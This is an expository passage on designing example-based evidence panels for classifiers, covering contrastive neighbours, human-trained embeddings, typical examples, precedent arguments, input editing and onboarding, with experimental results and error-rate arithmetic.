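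Fingerprint examiners are also more cautious than the Mayfield case might suggest. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* cites a study in which they wrongly matched prints 0.1 per cent of the time and wrongly excluded them 7.5 per cent of the time. Even so, if the 0.1 per cent rate applied to each of 15 look-alikes on a list, about 1.5 per cent of lists without the right person would lead to a false identification.

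Nobody knows how often face searches lead police to the wrong person. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. That is few compared with the number of searches. Stewart and Kukucka cite nearly 60,000 searches by untrained users at seven federal agencies alone. But the count includes only cases that came to light, and each wrongful arrest can do great harm. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

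Leads can also harm people before any arrest. The FBI began an intensive investigation of Mayfield, including 24-hour surveillance, as soon as its laboratory named him.

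## Choosing and displaying neighbours so that errors can be seen

Police use face search to find look-alikes, but the designer of an evidence panel has more choice about which cases to show. The designer can use the same index to retrieve the nearest cases of the predicted class, the nearest cases of several classes or the most typical cases of one class, and can decide how much to tell users about how the system picked them.

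A display informs people if it helps them tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but only persuades them if it makes them more willing to accept both.

### One neighbour from each likely class

A contrastive display includes some neighbours from classes other than the predicted one. The *PCNN* experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple version with bird photographs. For each of the five species it ranked most probable, the system showed the training photograph nearest to the new one, alongside its prediction. A second group of participants instead saw the five nearest photographs of the predicted species, much as in the 2022 experiment with birds.

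The 60 participants were lay volunteers from the researchers' institution. Each saw 30 verdicts, about half of them wrong, and judged each one right or wrong. The paper says the screen hid the classifier's confidence, but its screenshots show a percentage next to each verdict.

| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
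| All judgements correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People who saw five species caught 2.2 times as many mistakes as people who saw one, but they also rejected 2.2 times as many correct verdicts (20.22 against 9.01 per cent). Part of the effect was therefore general doubt, but the contrastive display also helped people tell correct verdicts from mistakes. If the people who saw one species had randomly changed enough acceptances to rejections to catch the same 49.31 per cent of mistakes, they would have accepted only 59 per cent of the correct verdicts. The people who saw five species accepted 79.78 per cent.

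### What the extra doubt costs

The system in the experiment is right 88.59 per cent of the time, so in normal use people would see far fewer mistakes than the participants did. If a share $e$ of verdicts is wrong, and people accept a share $a$ of right verdicts and reject a share $r$ of wrong ones, their accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,a+e\,r$$

For the contrastive display, this gives 0.8859 × 0.7978 + 0.1141 × 0.4931, or about 76 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates, assuming people would accept and reject verdicts at the same rates as in the experiment.

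| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Accept everything | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.41% (the system's real rate) | 88.6% | 83.2% | 76.3% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 73.7% |
| 29% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The contrastive display overtakes the other one when the mistakes it helps people catch outnumber the right verdicts it makes them reject. This happens when the error rate is above

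$$e^{*}=\frac{90.99-79.78}{(90.99-79.78)+(49.31-22.28)}\approx 29\%$$

Accepting every verdict also stops being the most accurate policy once about 29 per cent of verdicts are wrong. Rejecting verdicts improves accuracy only if the rejected ones are more likely to be wrong than right. With either display, people were about 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one, so a rejected verdict was probably wrong only if more than about 29 per cent of all verdicts were wrong.

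On accuracy alone, the panel of predicted-class neighbours is almost never the best choice. Below 29 per cent, it is better to accept everything, and above that the contrastive display does better. Because the experiment was small and participants differed, the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 18 to 44 per cent.

Plain accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. At the system's real error rate, the contrastive display is worth using if accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A dermatologist would probably say that it does when the verdict is "benign", since a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. With the peer-review detector, an editor who accepts a wrong "AI-written" verdict accuses an innocent reviewer, which may well be more than 3.2 times as bad as letting an AI-written review through.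 When the verdict is "human", accepting a wrong verdict lets an AI-written review through and rejecting a right one accuses an innocent reviewer, so the extra doubt the display creates probably isn't worth it.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

If a system automatically accepts its most confident verdicts, the cases left for people will have a higher error rate. Suppose a system gives wrong verdicts on 114 of 1,000 birds, and 80 of these mistakes are among its 200 least confident verdicts. If the system accepts the other 800 and people judge these 200 with the contrastive display, about 901 of the 1,000 decisions would be correct. If people judged the same 200 with photographs of the predicted species only, 893 would be correct, and with no human check, 886. If people used the contrastive display for all 1,000 birds, only 763 decisions would be correct.

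This is probably optimistic. The experiment drew its right verdicts at random, and people may well reject more of the right verdicts in which the classifier has low confidence. Also, no one would see the 34 confident mistakes. Before relying on such a scheme, a builder would need to measure the error rate below the chosen confidence level on new cases and check that it is above the break-even point.

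A person who rejects a wrong verdict still does not know the bird's species. The contrastive display has an advantage here because its panel would often include the right species, which was among the underlying classifier's five most probable for 97.48 per cent of photographs. The experiment did not measure this advantage, because participants could only answer yes or no.

### Embeddings trained on what people find similar

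Contrast is of little use if the photographs don't look similar to the person comparing them. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) argue that they often don't, because a network trained only to classify can place images close together that people find quite different. They therefore trained embeddings on human judgements as well as class labels.

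Online workers saw a reference image $x$ with two others and chose the one that looked more like it. Training then combined two losses:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{class}}+(1-\lambda)\sum\max\bigl(d(x,x^{+})-d(x,x^{-})+1,\;0\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong classifications, $x^{+}$ is the image that the worker chose, $x^{-}$ is the other one, and $d$ is the distance between embeddings. The second loss is zero when the chosen image is closer than the other by at least 1. If the chosen image is at distance 2.0 and the other at 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Liu and colleagues gave both losses equal weight ($\lambda=0.5$).

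They collected 4,000 such judgements for photographs of butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays that were either normal or showed pneumonia. Lay people then classified new images using two examples, one from each class. About 30 people used each kind of display, and none saw the classifier's prediction.

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
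| Nearest from each class, ordinary embeddings | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, human-trained embeddings | 95.3% | 79.1% |

For butterflies and moths, neighbours from the ordinary embeddings were worse than random examples. The classifier behind these embeddings was right 97.5 per cent of the time, so its accuracy is weak evidence that its neighbours will help people.

A simulation supports the view that the improvement came from human perception and not just from extra information about the classes. Liu and colleagues replaced people with a program that judged similarity by a fixed rule, and varied the judgements used for training. When $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ always came from the same class, so that the judgements contained no information about labels, the program was right 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 89.7 per cent for ordinary embeddings. With judgements derived from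 the labels alone, it was right 72.3 per cent of the time.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that people could catch the classifier's mistakes. The classifier made very few mistakes, and even with the best neighbours, lay people were less accurate than the classifier alone, particularly on X-rays (79.1 against 97.3 per cent). The display would be most useful where no accurate classifier exists, or where people know something that the classifier doesn't.

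### The nearest case of the opposite class

When there are only two classes, the simplest contrastive display shows the nearest example from each. As in the skin-lesion panel, counting the labels is useless, so the only evidence is whether the new case looks more like one example than the other.

Liu and colleagues call this selection neutral and compare it with one they call persuasive, which shows the nearest example of the predicted class beside the furthest example of the other class. With human-trained embeddings, the persuasive selection raised accuracy from 95.3 to 97.8 per cent on butterflies and moths and from 79.1 to 90.0 per cent on X-rays.

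The extra 11 points of accuracy on X-rays came from the classifier, whose prediction determined which class got the close match. People who picked the closer-looking example were therefore following a prediction they had never seen, and their accuracy rose because the prediction was nearly always right. If the prediction were wrong, the same rule would show a close match from the wrong class beside a poor match from the right one. Liu and colleagues used this selection only to test their embeddings and do not recommend it in practice.

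They also warn against having one model predict a class while another, trained to imitate human similarity judgements, is used to find examples that justify the prediction. They see this as persuasion rather than justification. The warning seems to conflict with the case for separate embedding models, whose neighbours can expose errors that the classifier's own embeddings would repeat. But the two positions are mostly compatible, because the effect of a separate model depends on which classes it searches. A model that is better at finding look-alikes makes wrong predictions more convincing if it searches only the predicted class, but it can find a better match under a different label if it searches every class.

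Showing the nearest case of the opposite class would probably help less for peer reviews than for moths, because editors can't easily judge authorship by eye. The panel would have to state the distances to the nearest case of each class, which are the two numbers behind a trust score.

Neutral selection can also mislead. Liu and colleagues note that a panel of close cases misrepresents the collection as a whole. If 99 in 100 stored X-rays were normal, a panel with one normal and one abnormal X-ray would give no sign of this.

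### Typical examples of the predicted class

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, choose examples only from the predicted class, and select those that are typical of the class rather than close to the new case. If the prediction is wrong, the new case should look out of place among them.

Their method works on images of handwritten digits:

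1. For 1,000 images of each digit, it hides parts of the image to find the regions that affect the classifier's prediction most.
2. It keeps the regions that recur across many images.
3. It discards those that matter little to the digit as a whole.
4. It groups the rest by shape and keeps one from each group, which leaves up to seven regions.
5. It makes a prototype of the digit by taking the median value of each pixel.
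6. It shows the three stored images of the predicted digit that differ least from the prototype in the chosen regions.

The score in the last step is

$$L=\sum_{i}\lVert M_i\odot(N-P)\rVert^{2}$$

where $N$ is a stored image, $P$ is the prototype, and $M_i$ is a mask that keeps only the pixels in region $i$. The new image does not appear in this formula. Unless the system first narrows the search to stored images near the new one, every image with the same verdict gets the same three examples. Calling them neighbours is a stretch, since they illustrate the verdict's class.

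Ford and Keane tested the method on 98 English speakers who judged digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. Each saw 36 predictions, half of them wrong, with either typical examples or ordinary nearest neighbours from the predicted class. On a scale from 1 to 5, people shown typical examples rated wrong predictions as less likely to be correct (2.49 against 2.83), while both groups gave right predictions almost the same ratings (4.33 and 4.35). The group shown typical examples judged 70 per cent of predictions correctly, compared with 65 per cent in the other group, and took 12.9 seconds per image instead of 15.7. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

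This display informed people, since it changed their view of wrong verdicts but not of correct ones. It seems to have avoided the drawback that the contrastive display had with birds. But the digits were clean and centred, so their median image still looks like a digit, whereas the median of a thousand photographs of terns would be a blur. The method also depends on the new image looking odd next to typical ones, as the bee-eater did among lorikeets. A tern of the wrong species might not look odd among other terns.

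### Precedents for and against

In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) apply to classifiers the method HYPO uses to argue both sides of a legal dispute. They describe cases by named factors, each known to favour one outcome. A past case settles a new one if every difference between them makes the past case's outcome more likely for the new case. When no past case settles the matter, two simulated players argue about the differences.

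The paper's example is a telephone company that wants to predict whether a customer, Charlie, will leave. Alice, another customer, stayed. According to the paper's table, the only difference between them is that Charlie never received a gift from the company. The player defending the verdict "stays" cites Alice. The opponent points to the missing gift and cites Bob, a customer who left. The defender then has to explain why the missing gift doesn't change the verdict and show that Charlie is unlike Bob. If the opponent runs out of replies, the verdict counts as justified.

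A reader can dispute an argument like this point by point, which is impossible with a cosine of 0.67. But the method lets the defender answer any difference by saying that it doesn't matter, without giving a reason. Charlie's case shows how tempting this reply is. He is no better than Alice on any factor, so nothing in the table can make up for the missing gift. Yet the published dialogue says that his attendance at a recent event does, even though Alice attended too.

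Peters, Bex and Prakken point out in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (August 2026) that the method can justify any prediction when this reply is available. The existence of a justification then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it may persuade people but is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

The 2026 paper turns the method into a classifier and removes the guarantee. The defender can now dismiss a weakness only by pointing to a strength that matters more in the data. Some cases end up with an argument for one outcome, some with arguments for both and some with none. Peters and colleagues regard the lack of any justified outcome as informative. A panel could usefully report which of the three results occurred. The experiments compare the method's accuracy with that of decision trees and random forests on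 four datasets, but they don't test how readers respond to the arguments.

Past cases often contradict one another. In a dataset of convicted offenders, about 21 per cent of cases conflicted with another case under the rule above. The 2023 paper therefore gives each precedent $c$ a score for how well the rest of the collection supports it. The simplest version is

$$\alpha(c)=\frac{n_a(c)}{n_a(c)+n_d(c)}$$

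where $n_a$ counts the cases that are at least as strong for the outcome and had it, including $c$ itself, and $n_d$ counts those that are at least as strong and had the opposite one. With three cases in favour and one against, the score is 0.75. The method uses such scores to choose which precedents to cite, which makes the arguments more consistent but can also keep the conflict out of sight. Showing the score would tell the reader that one comparable case in four went the other way.

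Peters and colleagues also propose that companies that can't share their training data use the classifier's own past predictions as precedents. They see it as an advantage that this brings the justification closer to the classifier, but it is a serious drawback for corroboration, because a classifier that has repeatedly made the same mistake will have many precedents for making it again. The fraud panel avoided this problem because its labels recorded how each past alert turned out.

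### Editing the case and watching the neighbours change

A tool can also let people test the search themselves. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built one for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It finds the 50 stored heartbeats nearest to a new one, whatever their class, and shows how many belong to each of four classes. The user can overlay the curves of selected neighbours, and can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the new heartbeat to see how the neighbours change.

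Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three displays. In each, they saw 8 right and 4 wrong predictions.

| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, probability and highlighted regions | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

The neighbours made participants less likely to accept wrong predictions without making them reject more of the right ones. Participants often responded to a wrong prediction by asking for more information about the patient rather than rejecting it outright. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 56 judgements of wrong predictions per display, but the direction fits the earlier experiment on income and professions, where neighbours could also contradict the prediction.

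The editor did not improve on the neighbours alone, and one participant's experience suggests why. The participant thought that the classifier had called a heartbeat abnormal because it was narrow. When the participant stretched the heartbeat, the neighbours became mostly normal, which made the participant more confident in the original classification. But the test had only confirmed that the classifier was relying on width, and a classifier can do that consistently and still be wrong about this patient.

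Editing is more informative when it shows that a verdict depends on something trivial. Suresh and colleagues also built a prototype for drawings, and when they erased the inner rings of an onion, nearly all the neighbours changed to blueberries. For a peer review, an editor could replace the name of a recent method with that of an older one. If the neighbours changed from AI-written to human-written, the original neighbours had probably matched the review's topic rather than its author.

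### Practising with neighbours before the task

Neighbours can also teach people where a classifier is reliable before they start using it. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, tested this with 16 therapists who assessed stroke patients' arm movements from videos. In one condition, the therapists could learn about the system before the task by exploring similar past cases, each showing the patient's condition, how well the classifier had done and how far therapists had agreed on the label. In both conditions, the system highlighted important features of the movement during the task.

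The scores below are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the therapists' assessments before and after they saw the classifier's output.

| Classifier's output | Without practice on neighbours | With practice on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 84 to 88 | 87 to 88 |
| Wrong | 79 to 68 | 86 to 79 |
| All cases | 81 to 78 | 86 to 84 |

After practice, wrong outputs lowered accuracy by 7 points instead of 11, but right outputs raised it by 1 point instead of 4. The therapists were already more accurate in the practice condition before they saw any output, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Overall, 89.6 per cent of their final decisions were right with practice and 88.9 per cent without it, a difference of about one decision in 140. The paper's discussion gives the gain as 2.7 points, but its table shows 0.7.

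Information about the classifier's past mistakes ought to help people judge it, but this experiment is too small to show whether it does. The classifier made the therapists perform slightly worse in both conditions, probably because half of its outputs were wrong.

### What the panel should state

To interpret any set of retrieved cases, a reader needs to know how close they are to the current case, how common each class is in the index, where the labels came from and how the system selected the cases. The experiments above tested some of this information, but always together with other display features.

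| Fact | What people saw in these experiments | What the experiments did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Physicians saw neighbours in order of similarity | Whether stating the distance helps |
| Base rate | Physicians saw the number of neighbours in each class | Whether stating each class's share of the index helps |
| Source of the labels | Therapists saw how far colleagues agreed on each label | Whether this information helps by itself |
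| Selection | Lay people saw neighbours chosen by different rules | Whether telling people the rule helps |

Suresh and colleagues considered showing distances but left them out because a distance between embeddings is not meaningful to physicians. A panel could instead show how often a case with no real counterpart in the index gets a match at least as close as the one displayed.

Suresh and colleagues also found that participants never thought of the base rate on their own. One type of abnormal heartbeat made up only 2.7 per cent of the training data, so its neighbours were often poor matches. This confused participants until the researchers explained it after the study. They therefore recommend telling users how common each class is in the data.

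In the same study, the people who labelled the heartbeats could see the beats before and after each one, which the participants couldn't. Some neighbours looked identical but had different labels, and one participant asked what the labels were based on. A sentence on the screen could have explained that the labellers had also seen the surrounding beats.

For the peer-review detector, the statement might read: "These are the three closest of 7,772 stored reviews, chosen without regard to the verdict. Of the stored reviews, 74 per cent are labelled human-written, and all of those date from 2016 or 2017. Every stored review of a later paper is AI-written." An editor who read the last sentence would have good reason to discount three AI-written neighbours of a review from 2026. The builders could test whether editors do so by showing them the same cases with and without the statement and counting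 how many right and wrong verdicts they accept.
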